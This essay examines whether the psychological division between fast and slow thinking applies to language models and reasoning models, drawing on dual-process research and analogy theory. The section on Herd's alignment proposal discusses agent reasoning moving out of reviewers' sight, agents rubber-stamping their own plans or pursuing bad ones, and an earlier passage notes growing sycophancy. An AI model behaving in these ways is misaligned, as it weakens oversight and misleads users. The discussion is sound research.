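# Whether the division between fast and slow thinking carries over from humans to AI reasoning systems

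## Two kinds of thinking in psychology, and how AI researchers borrowed them

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds. One is fast and automatic, as when an adult hears "two plus two" and has the answer before trying to find it. The other is slow and deliberate, as when the same adult multiplies 17 by 24. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the division famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls them System 1 and System 2. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology. Researchers have used it to explain logical errors, moral judgement, medical diagnosis and why people fall for fake news.

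AI researchers have borrowed the terms System 1 and System 2 from psychology and apply them to language models, game-playing programs and commercial products with a "thinking" mode. It is disputed whether the human division holds for these machines or would hold for future designs. Psychologists still disagree about whether it holds even for humans.

### The bat-and-ball question

The standard example is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

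The answer that comes to most people is 10 cents. It is wrong, since a 10-cent ball would mean a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, and the two together cost 110:

x + (x + 100) = 110
2x = 10
x = 5

So the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. A schoolchild could do the algebra. The question interests psychologists because people who could easily solve it still get it wrong.

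The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich explain the error with their default-interventionist theory. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they propose that fast processing supplies a default answer, which slow processing may then intervene to replace. Here the default is ten cents, and many people never check it because checking takes effort, which people tend to avoid. Kahneman's theory has the same structure. In a rival theory from the psychologist Steven Sloman, both kinds of processing run side by side from the start, and any conflict between their answers has to be resolved.

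### What makes a process Type 1 or Type 2

Psychologists have attached many other properties to the two kinds of thinking, and for years they listed them in two-column tables. Readers took the tables to mean that every fast process must also be unconscious, associative and error-prone. Evans and Stanovich admit that their own earlier writing encouraged this reading. Their 2013 article separates the few features that define each kind of thinking from the many that tend to accompany it.

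| Feature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | not required | required | defining |
| Characteristic operation | runs autonomously | cognitive decoupling, mental simulation | defining |
| Speed | fast | slow | typical |
| Capacity | high | limited | typical |
| Order of steps | parallel | serial | typical |
| Awareness | nonconscious | conscious | typical |
| Control | automatic | controlled | typical |
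| Answers on reasoning tests | biased | correct by the usual norms | typical |
| Link with cognitive ability | independent | correlated | typical |

Working memory is the small mental store in which people hold and manipulate what they are currently thinking about, such as the partial results of a multiplication. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no deliberate attention. For example, a literate adult who looks at a word cannot help reading it. Cognitive decoupling is the ability to keep a supposition separate from a belief. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who sees an apple in a tree and can imagine knocking it down with a stone without coming to believe that it has fallen.

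Type 1 processing is autonomous thinking that makes little demand on working memory, and Type 2 processing is thinking that depends on working memory and can handle hypotheticals. Speed is no longer part of the definition. Evans lists two common fallacies about the theory: that fast thinking must be Type 1, and that Type 1 processing causes all the errors and Type 2 processing all the correct answers. A practised expert can give the right answer immediately, while someone who reasons slowly and carefully from a bad rule will get the wrong one. Evans and Stanovich expect automatic answers to do worst in what they call hostile environments, where familiar cues are missing or where other people, such as advertisers, have arranged the cues for their own profit.

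The change from "System" to "Type" was part of the same revision. Stanovich coined "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral labels for about a dozen theories that had developed separately; by 2004 the list had reached 23. Both authors later gave the labels up. "System 1" sounds like one thing but covers many, including emotional regulation, implicit learning and skills that practice has made automatic. The word "system" also suggests that exactly two mental mechanisms are responsible for all the processing, which is a stronger claim than most theorists want to make. Some authors had also tied it to the idea of an ancient animal mind and a newer human one. Using "Type" commits a theorist to two qualitatively different forms of processing, but not to a particular number of underlying systems.

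Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of thinking from modes. A person can work through a rule slowly and carefully or quickly and casually. These modes vary continuously within Type 2 processing. In their view, a smooth range from careless to careful thought is therefore not evidence against a sharp boundary between Type 1 and Type 2.

### Clusters and mechanisms

The philosopher Richard Samuels separated two claims that dual-process theorists usually make together, as Sorensen (2016) explains in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, a master's thesis that argues against the theory. The dual-cluster thesis holds that the properties of the two types of thinking come in two bundles, so a process with some of the Type 1 properties will probably have the rest. The dual-systems thesis holds that each bundle has its own mechanism, or set of mechanisms, which explains why its properties occur together.

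A theorist can accept the first thesis and stay neutral on the second. Thinking might fall into two bundles for another reason, such as the tasks people face being either easy or hard. Evans and Stanovich hold a version of both theses. They say that two genuine types of process will engage distinct cognitive and neurological systems, but that each type may involve more than one system.

Samuels also identified the chief threat to the clusters, the crossover problem, in which processes have properties from both columns. Judging the size of a number written in Arabic numerals takes about 200 milliseconds and appears to happen automatically, as a Type 1 process should. But the older tables placed such processes in an ancient part of the mind, and Arabic numerals are far too recent for that. A theorist can accommodate one such case by removing "evolutionarily old" from the list, but if crossover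 were widespread, there would be no clusters left to explain.

Sorensen argues that crossover is widespread, and sensibly proposes testing for it with properties that could easily occur separately, such as being unconscious and being associative. Automatic processes are fast more or less by definition, so finding those two properties together is uninformative. Sorensen asks for properties to co-occur more than 80 per cent of the time, but admits that the figure is arbitrary.

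### The dispute over the human division

Magda Osman argued in 2004 that the evidence for two systems fits a single system equally well, and that implicit processing, automaticity and consciousness do not occur together as the tables imply. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul added in 2009 that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on questionable methods. Keren later raised the simpler objection that if a property such as automaticity comes in degrees, it is unclear where the line between the two systems falls (quoted in Nadurak, 2021, *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*).

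Evans and Stanovich reply to the complaint about clusters that no theorist ever claimed a perfect alignment, and that a single property that divides all cases cleanly is enough to establish two types. They answer the claim that one system suffices with experiments, many of them on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In one set of experiments, 71 per cent of participants judged an invalid argument to be valid when it had the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same form concluding that some millionaires are not rich.

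As Evans and Stanovich concede, this shows only that logic and belief both influence the answer. They base their case on the finding that when people have to hurry or hold something else in mind, logical accuracy falls and belief bias rises. If the task had only become harder, we would expect more guessing, so both belief and logic would influence answers less. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which different regions are active during belief-based and logic-based answers.

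The distinction's weak point is its definition, because its defenders have not settled on a criterion. Keren objects that reliance on working memory is a matter of degree, and Evans and Stanovich's own wording, that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on it, implies as much. Autonomy covers too much as a criterion, since visual perception is autonomous and nobody would call it reasoning. Evans has since tried to narrow Type 1 by adding the feeling of rightness that comes with intuitive answers, while Nadurak would drop working memory and classify individual mental acts by whether the thinker consciously controls them.

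David Melnikoff and John Bargh reopened the argument about clusters in their 2018 article *The Mythical Number Two*. They pointed out that nobody had measured whether four properties of Type 1 processing (efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious) occur together. They also listed processes that have some of these properties but not others. A skilled typist types without monitoring each finger but never starts typing without meaning to, so the skill is unconscious but intentional. The bat-and-ball error is also mixed, because people cannot stop "10 cents" from coming to mind, but it comes only if they intend to solve the problem.

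In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, replied that the alignment of properties was never essential and that a theory could rest on one dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) responded in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, and therefore no theory. They also quoted the group's own papers, which still describe Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and undemanding together.

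Both sides overreach a little. Evans and Stanovich do predict correlations, but only under stated conditions. For example, Type 2 processing should correlate with correct answers on unfamiliar problems, but much less so when people already know the answer from experience. Melnikoff and Bargh are right that these predictions are the only testable part of the theory, and that anyone who falls back on the bare definition whenever a correlation fails is no longer making a claim that evidence could refute.

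Wim De Neys signed the defenders' reply in 2018 and has since become one of the theory's sharper critics. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) disputes the assumption of exclusivity, which holds that only deliberation can produce the correct answer on problems like the bat and ball. The best evidence against it comes from experiments in which people answer twice, first under a tight deadline, often while memorising something irrelevant, and then with as much time as they like. If exclusivity held, people who finish with the correct answer, 5 cents, should have started with 10. Often they had answered 5 cents from the start, which is also hard to reconcile with Melnikoff and Bargh's picture of an unstoppable first error.

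De Neys also cites a large study of reasoning biases in which limits on deliberation cut accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent. In these experiments, then, deliberation corrects a hunch only occasionally. De Neys admits that exclusivity can never be ruled out completely, because the theory sets no time limit beyond which thinking counts as deliberate, so a defender can always suspect a little quick deliberation before the first answer. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reject De Neys's conclusion outright and find abundant evidence for exclusivity in research on how people work out what others think.

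De Neys's second complaint is about how people switch from fast to slow thinking. If people start deliberating when they notice a conflict between their intuition and the deliberate answer, they must already have the deliberate answer, and so must already have deliberated. Running both processes all the time avoids this circularity but wastes the effort that fast thinking is supposed to save. The wider problem is deciding how to think about a question and for how long, which AI researchers call metareasoning.

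De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, concludes that no good evidence settles whether humans have one kind of thinking process or two, and that psychologists should drop the question because the answer would not tell them how thinking works. Dewey, in a published comment on that article, replies that the question is worth asking when framed as whether thought processes carry out one type of algorithm or two. That version is useful here because one can ask it about a machine without first deciding whether the machine is conscious or makes an effort.

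### The AI terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected numerical units. Training adjusts the connections until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces one token, which is added to the input for the next pass.

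A language model can answer the bat-and-ball question straight away, or it can first write out the algebra. The text it writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much the model thinks first. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, this setting looks more like a choice of mode than a choice of type, since it raises or lowers the amount of working. In distillation, developers instead train a model to give directly the outputs that a slower or larger system produced, somewhat as practice lets a person remember the answer to a sum they once had to work out.

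These parts understandably remind people of Type 1 and Type 2. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* proposes that human Type 2 thinking consists largely of Type 1 steps, chained together through working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might recall that 10 times 24 is 240, hold on to that, work out that 7 times 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. The essay is about people, but the analogy to a language model is easy to draw, with forward passes as the automatic steps and the written text as the memory.

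### How the vocabulary entered AI

In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), gave a lecture at the NeurIPS conference titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. Bengio argued that neural networks had so far done well at what people do intuitively, such as recognising objects, and that the next job was to extend them to what people do deliberately, such as reasoning and planning. The following year Grady Booch of IBM and colleagues published *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, which treats Kahneman's theory as a source of ideas for giving machines abilities they lacked. The psychologist De Neys counts "machine thinking" among the fields to which researchers had applied dual-process models by 2020.

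Kahneman broadly agreed with Bengio's classification. In a January 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described deep learning as closer to System 1 than to System 2, because it matched patterns and made predictions but could not reason or grasp causes. He was talking about the networks of that time, years before the first reasoning models. He was also only pointing out a resemblance, since he always presented the two systems as convenient fictions for describing what minds do, not as parts of the mind.

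Later authors have divided the two systems differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a manual for engineers, uses "System 1" for models that turn an input into a decision in one forward pass or a few, such as a spam filter or a program that ranks search results. The practical reason is speed. Roitman gives typical response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for these models and half a second to five seconds for a large language model. Roitman calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token after another. A third usage applies both terms to a single language model, which counts as System 1 when it answers at once and as System 2 when it writes a chain of thought first.

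The three usages can classify the same event differently. If a chatbot replies "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball question without showing any working, the reply is System 1 under the 2019 usage because a deep network produced it. It is also System 1 under the chain-of-thought usage because the chatbot wrote out no reasoning. Under Roitman's usage, it is the output of a System 2 machine. None of the three usages distinguishes the systems by working memory or decoupling, the features that define the two types for Evans and Stanovich. The chain-of-thought usage comes closest to their definition, because a model that writes out its algebra has somewhere to keep the intermediate results.

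## The case for and against carrying the division over to AI

The claim that AI systems think fast and slow can mean at least three things. Behavioural transfer is the claim that AI systems show the human pattern of errors and effort. A model that fits the pattern would tend to answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball question when it replies at once, and "5 cents" when it works the problem through. Structural transfer is the claim that AI systems contain two separable kinds of processing. Convergence is the wider claim that capable reasoners in general, including future AI, will have the division because it is a good solution to a problem they share. Similarly, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately because a lens is a good way to form an image.

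Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the others. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental language model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal computation many times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model favours the wrong answer, "jars", and after more it favours "glow sticks". Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model has a hasty system and a careful one, but both answers come from a single process that ran for longer in the second case.

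Separate mechanisms can also exist without anything like fast and slow thinking. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues on small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A trained network can contain several algorithms for the same sum, and a cruder one may interfere with a more general one. These algorithms are separable, but they run side by side and none of them deliberates. Structural transfer therefore requires two mechanisms that differ in roughly the way Type 1 and Type 2 processing do.

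The convergence claim needs a different kind of evidence. A language model that makes human errors may have learned them from human text, so its errors are weak evidence about a system not trained on such text.

### The non-transfer argument

Some people reject the whole comparison. Under *Intelligence, Fast and Slow*, an online post, one commenter calls any analogy between the workings of the brain and those of machine learning "very loose". The commenter adds that the two-system division sheds no useful light on why neural networks are hard to interpret. Spelled out, the non-transfer argument runs as follows:

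1. The human division reflects the hardware of the brain, the course of human evolution and human limits, such as a small working memory.
2. An AI system need not share any of these.
3. A feature of one system is a good guide to another only if both share whatever produced it.
4. The human division is therefore a poor guide to AI, and poorest of all for architectures that nobody has built yet.

Psychologists' explanations give the opening premise some support. *A taxonomy of bias: The cognitive miser*, a LessWrong post about Stanovich's work, explains that humans evolved to be cognitive misers, avoiding Type 2 processing when they can because it takes energy. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths likewise traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to human limits. A language model has different limits. It can refer back to many thousands of tokens, while a person can keep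 only a few items in mind. This difference matters more than, say, the one between neurons and silicon, because Type 2 processing is defined partly by its reliance on working memory.

The same premise may exaggerate how much the division depends on special hardware, though. Only a few million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, which is little time for evolution to build a new mechanism for deliberation from nothing. Deliberation may instead be a new way of using older automatic processes. That would fit the proposal in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* that Type 2 thinking chains Type 1 steps together. The essay also quotes Evans, who compares Type 2 systems to committees that the brain assembles for one problem and then disbands. If that is right, any system with good automatic steps and somewhere to keep intermediate results has most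 of what deliberation requires.

The third premise is sound as a rule about evidence, but it supports only a limited conclusion, because two systems can have the same feature for different reasons. A language model does a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. That limit is a reason to spread a hard problem over many steps, and it has nothing to do with neurons or evolution. The non-transfer argument can therefore show that the human case is weak evidence about AI, but not that AI lacks the division. For architectures that haven't been built, we know too little to predict confidently either way.

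### The default-extension argument

The opposing argument starts from the lack of anything better to go on:

1. Humans are the best-studied general reasoners.
2. Language models learn from human text, which records how people reason and where they go wrong.
3. Similar problems tend to have similar solutions, and AI systems face many of the problems that people face.
4. We should therefore assume that the human division holds for AI until someone shows a relevant difference.

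Many researchers extend the division without stating any such argument. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) calls the dual-process framework a "useful metaphor" for language models because they increasingly behave like humans. Roitman introduces the terms to engineers with a table of paired properties adapted from Kahneman and from Stanovich's earlier work, the kind of table that Evans and Stanovich later found misleading.

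Humans are the best-studied reasoners, which makes them a convenient place to start but does not make them typical. A chemist can generalise from the melting point of one pure sample because other pure samples of the same compound melt at the same temperature. Nobody has shown that reasoners are alike enough to generalise from humans, who are a single species.

Because language models learn from human text, there is good reason to expect human patterns of behaviour to carry over to them. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* attributes the errors that models share with people to statistical patterns learned from large bodies of text. But text mostly records what people concluded, and only sometimes how they got there. A model could learn from web pages that people say "10 cents" in answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and that the right answer is 5 cents, without acquiring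 two kinds of processing. The argument also doesn't apply to a program that learned a game by playing against itself.

Even the behavioural resemblance may weaken as developers change how they train models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software through its screens, reviews the earlier findings. Older models systematically reproduced people's intuitive errors. Reasoning models seem to make fewer of these, but they still err systematically, and not always as humans do. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view, increases with model size and with more training on human feedback. People also flatter each other, but dual-process theory does not predict that flattery should increase with that kind of training.

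The remaining premise, that similar problems have similar solutions, is the only one that could apply to future architectures. It is a loose version of the convergence claim.

### The LessWrong exchange about search programs

Commenters on LessWrong's *A taxonomy of bias: The cognitive miser* argued over the convergence claim. One had written that humans have no evolved tendency to use Type 2 thinking "because we mostly suck at it". The commenter wnewman suggested that Type 2 thinking might take a lot of computation for any reasoner. The evidence came from programs that solve problems by search. A chess program, for example, explores possible moves and replies, and applies a quick rule of thumb to judge the resulting positions. The quick judgement resembles Type 1 processing and the exploration resembles Type 2. Programmers put as much as they can into the quick judgement and treat search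 as computationally demanding.

According to wnewman, this two-layer design had survived competition among hundreds of independent chess programmers, which made it unlikely that they all shared a blind spot. The two layers, or the relative amounts of computation they use, might therefore be "properties of good solutions to this kind of problem".

One commenter reversed the explanation, arguing that deliberation takes fewer resources everywhere if done efficiently, and that people avoid it only because the brain has to emulate it on hardware suited to Type 1 processing. A follow-up comment gave the brain's deliberate capacity as a pitiful "7 bits and 200 hz". The commenter who replied had also written AI programs, and remembered spending most of the effort on smarter search to reduce calls to a computationally demanding evaluation routine. Another programmer agreed with wnewman, having found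 it more efficient to hardwire as much as possible.

These programmers could all be right about their own programs. Suppose each chess position offers 30 legal moves and the program looks ahead four moves, two for each side. Without shortcuts, it has to judge 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions. Judging one position takes almost no time compared with the whole search, which is wnewman's point. But judging all of them takes up most of the search time, so a programmer who finds a way to skip half of them saves nearly half the time. Both sides were describing programs with two layers, and they disagreed about which layer used more computing time.

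The replier's account of the brain therefore threatens the convergence claim less than it first appears to. It does challenge the idea that deliberation must be the part that uses more resources, and with it the explanation that people are cognitive misers for reasons that would apply to any mind. The more serious difficulty, which the replier also conceded, is that people can draw all sorts of arbitrary distinctions between "1" and "2" once they generalise away from humans. Exploring a move on an internal copy of the board is a fair match for cognitive decoupling, but a chess program's division between judging and exploring is not evidence about working memory in the human sense.

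Even so, wnewman's evidence bears on convergence more directly than evidence from language models does, because a hand-written chess program did not learn its design from human text. But the designs were less independent than they sound. Chess programmers read each other's work, use similar computers and have human minds, so they may have copied one another or modeled their programs on their own thinking.

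In a later discussion on the forum, one commenter applied the convergence claim to AI that learns. Because deliberate thought helps with so many things, they expected a wide range of architectures with something like goals to be pushed from System 1 towards System 2. They granted that the language models of the time did not develop deliberate thought naturally, since training on one token at a time could not directly favour a good sequence of steps. Developers have since removed that obstacle with reinforcement learning on whole chains of thought. OpenAI reported that its early reasoning model o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. This supports the prediction, but o1 had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, so it may have drawn these habits from people.

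Another commenter accepted that a language model acts as System 1 inside a larger agent, but doubted that its fast answers would closely resemble human intuition. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, was trained on more text than any person has read, yet such models had trouble counting and identifying the letters in words. The commenter expected a large enough model to use fast System 1 processing to produce polished text that would take a team of people days or weeks to write. On that view, a machine could have both systems but divide work between them quite differently from people, so it might not need to deliberate over tasks that people do.

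### When a known similarity supports a further one

Both arguments depend on how far one may reason by analogy from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a source and a target and infers that the target shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is human thinking and the target is a language model.

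| | Human thinking | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | makes intuitive errors on trick questions | older models made many of the same errors |
| Known similarity | often does better on unfamiliar problems with time to think | often do better on hard problems with a chain of thought |
| Known difference | keeps a few items in working memory | can refer back to many thousands of tokens |
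| Known difference | evolved, and learns through a body | trained on more text than anyone could read |
| Inferred similarity | two kinds of processing (itself disputed) | two kinds of processing? |

Counting similarities and differences will not settle whether the division carries over to AI. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. These similarities are real, but none was known to make a planet habitable. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected to the inferred one in the source, the case being reasoned from. She also ruled out an analogy if the target turns out to lack something essential to the source. For instance, physicists had used fluid flow as a guide to heat conduction, but Hesse held that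 this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He reasoned from twelve other properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed looser conditions. He requires the person making the analogy to state a clear connection within the source, which may be causal, statistical or of some other kind. He also requires that no critical difference would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

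Applied to AI, Bartha's conditions show that the dispute is hard to settle because much of it is about why humans have the division. Inferring two kinds of processing from human-like errors requires a clear connection between such errors and two kinds of processing in humans, which psychologists who favour a single system deny. Inferring the division from shared circumstances requires knowing which circumstances produce it in people. The analogy fails if the cause is a working memory that holds only a few items, because language models differ from people in that respect. But if the cause is that thinking takes time and some problems need more of it than others, language models share the cause, since every extra token takes time and money.

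John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rules for analogy will work. He thinks each good analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. For fast and slow thinking, the corresponding fact would be the convergence claim, that capable reasoners in general develop the division. But if we already knew that, we could apply it to AI directly and would hardly need the human example. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, objects that an analogy often leads to such a covering fact rather than starting from it. This describes the present case well, because the human division suggests the convergence claim as a conjecture that still has to be tested.

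Bartha's conditions are also meant to show only that a hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate. The default-extension argument has a stronger conclusion, that we should assume the division carries over to AI until someone refutes it.

### Who has to prove what

Bartha imagines an argument by analogy as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. This gives a reasonable way to share the burden of proof. Someone who extends the human division to AI should first state what produces it in humans and why AI would share the cause. Once they have done so, the critic should find a difference that matters. The default-extension argument leaves out the advocate's step, and critics who merely point out that computers are not brains have not shown that this difference matters.

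Millière and Rathkopf consider an objection close to the default-extension argument. Humans are the only indisputable example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from human data, so perhaps human cognition is the only proper standard. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they use those abilities to guide the search, not as conditions that a machine must meet. Researchers might look for Type 1 and Type 2 processing in a model, find something that only partly fits, and revise their categories. After enough revisions, the categories that best explain machines may no longer resemble the human ones.

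Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, their term for the assumption that a model's method cannot be genuinely competent if it differs from the human one. A network can add even if it uses an unfamiliar method, as long as the method is general. Similarly, a model that works through a problem without anything like human working memory may be deliberating in every respect that matters for getting the answer right, though this doesn't settle whether its processing should be called Type 2.

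Sceptics can also exaggerate the difference between people and machines by idealising people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias anthropofabulation and finds it in several standard criticisms of deep learning. One is that neural networks need far more examples than humans do. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the infant's brain may replay the experience during sleep. Counted fairly, the infant might have had tens of thousands of examples instead of one. Buckner did not discuss language or claim to have shown that networks think like people. The warning against idealising people still applies to anyone who contrasts impulsive machines with reflective humans, because many people wrongly answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

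Unequal tests can create false differences too. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A critic who relies on a result like the original one has not yet found a relevant difference between people and models.

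Psychologists have had much the same dispute about animals for over a century. Under Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, they should prefer the least mentalistic fair interpretation of what an animal does. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that researchers have often misread the canon as a ban on mentalistic explanations, when Morgan only wanted to stop them from accepting an interpretation by default. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similarly limited use, in which the canon applies only where there is good evidence that the animal has the simpler capacity. By that standard, someone who dismisses a model's careful working as memorised text should have evidence that the model memorised it, and someone who calls it Type 2 processing needs evidence as well.

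### Herd's proposal for aligning agents

The alignment researcher Seth Herd has proposed "System 2 alignment," which uses the deliberation of AI agents to keep them pursuing the goals people intend. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The proposal has three parts. In review, the agent or a fresh copy of the model checks an important action before it happens. It might check whether the action would break a rule, waste the user's money or change the agent's beliefs in a way that alters its goals. For example, an agent that decided that "person" covers every intelligent being might interpret its instructions quite differently. In deliberation, developers train the model to consider its rules while it reasons. OpenAI has done this with deliberative alignment, and in one published example o1 decoded a request written in cipher, recognised that its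 rules forbade an answer and refused. The last part, thought management, means asking whether the current line of thought is worth pursuing.

Herd expects developers to build much of this anyway, because it makes agents more useful. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of five subtasks, it has only a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of completing all five. People finish long projects despite frequent mistakes because they notice many of them and try again. Agents that learn to do the same will already have most of what they need to check their own conduct.

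The proposal depends on slow reasoning influencing what the agent does, not on structural transfer, let alone the convergence claim. Herd is openly unsure that slow reasoning will have this influence. Heavy reinforcement learning might move the useful reasoning out of the written text and into the network's internal states, where a reviewer could not read it. An agent that reviews its own plan may also just approve it, so Herd prefers an independent reviewer.

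If behavioural transfer holds, human psychology suggests other ways the proposal could fail. *A taxonomy of bias: The cognitive miser* reports that intelligence correlates at 0.3 to 0.4 with performance on tests of rational thinking when people are told to be detached and objective, but hardly at all without that instruction. Stanovich explains that people who are able to deliberate are not necessarily inclined to start. The post also describes an experiment in which people won a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean. Between 30 and 40 per cent chose a can with 8 red beans in 100 over a can with 1 in 10, though many of them knew the odds were worse. An agent might similarly recognise that a plan is bad and carry it out anyway. An outside reviewer could block the action, but an agent told to do something else may return to the same plan, and Herd has no good answer to this problem.

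## How to tell two kinds of processing from one

People usually do better on hard problems when they take longer, but this does not show that they have a second way of thinking. Suppose a bag holds red and blue balls, 60 per cent of them red, and two people have to say which colour is more common. The first draws one ball and names its colour, which gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The second draws 25 times, putting the ball back after each draw, and names the colour that came up most often, which gives the right answer about 85 per cent of the time. The second person is slower and more accurate, but both use the same method with a different number of draws.

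Many psychologists model a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, note that a higher threshold could explain why people who are told to deliberate give slower and better answers. It could also explain why a language model improves when it writes a longer chain of thought. To support structural transfer, researchers need a result that one process could not produce just by running for longer.

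### Dissociations and memory load

The traditional test is to look for a dissociation. In a single dissociation, some change affects performance on one task but not on another. A double dissociation adds a second change that affects the second task but not the first. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) gives the standard example from memory research. Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for events but not the learning of habits and skills, while damage to the striatum does the reverse.

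A single dissociation is weak evidence of two kinds of processing because one task may be harder, and any damage will show up first in the harder task. Difficulty can't explain the results if a different kind of damage harms only the easier task.

Psychologists who study reasoning often test for two kinds of processing by loading participants' working memory. A participant might hold a pattern of dots in memory while judging whether an argument is valid. If logical answers depend on Type 2 processing, and Type 2 processing depends on working memory, the load should reduce accuracy most when logic and belief favour different answers. When they agree, belief alone gives the right answer, so the load should have little effect. Wim De Neys reported this pattern in 2006.

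However, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, show that one process could produce the same pattern. The usual inference assumes that accuracy rises in proportion to whatever drives it, which cannot be true near 100 per cent. Suppose that accuracy depends on a single quantity s, the strength of the correct answer in the person's mind, by a common S-shaped formula:

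accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Now let a memory load reduce s by exactly 1 on every problem.

| Problem | s without load | Accuracy | s with load | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and belief agree | 3 | 95% | 2 | 88% | 7 points |
| Logic and belief conflict | 1 | 73% | 0 | 50% | 23 points |

The load affected both problems in the same way, but accuracy fell three times as far on the second. A researcher who saw only the percentages might conclude that the load had disabled a separate logical process.

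Perfect dissociations have problems too. *State-Trace Analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) cites John Dunn's argument that an experiment can show that a change affects a task but never that it has no effect. Even a double dissociation is not conclusive, because single-system computer models can produce one, as Ashby and Bamber point out.

### Answering twice

In the two-response procedure, people answer a question quickly, then answer it again with time to think. Those whose final answer is correct usually gave the correct answer the first time. Bago and De Neys ran four such experiments in *Fast logic?*, using several methods to keep people from deliberating before their first answer. According to De Neys, the result typically holds under shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads, and also appears in experiments on moral choices and on sharing money.

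People who get the answer wrong often show signs of noticing a problem. One task resembles the jelly-bean experiment, with 1 red marble in 10 on a small tray and 9 in 100 on a large one. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles in 100, so it is the better choice. In studies of this kind, people who answer wrong typically take longer and feel less confident than they do on the control version, even under time pressure. A few studies did not find this effect.

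We can't tell from any of this how many processes people have, which De Neys treats as a separate question. To see why, suppose someone drawing from the bag of balls guesses after one draw, then draws 24 more times and gives a final answer based on all 25.

| First answer | Final answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 53% |
| wrong | right | 31% |
| right | wrong | 7% |
| wrong | wrong | 9% |

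The person used only one process, yet most correct final answers were correct from the start and some first answers needed correcting, as in the experiments.

### State-trace analysis

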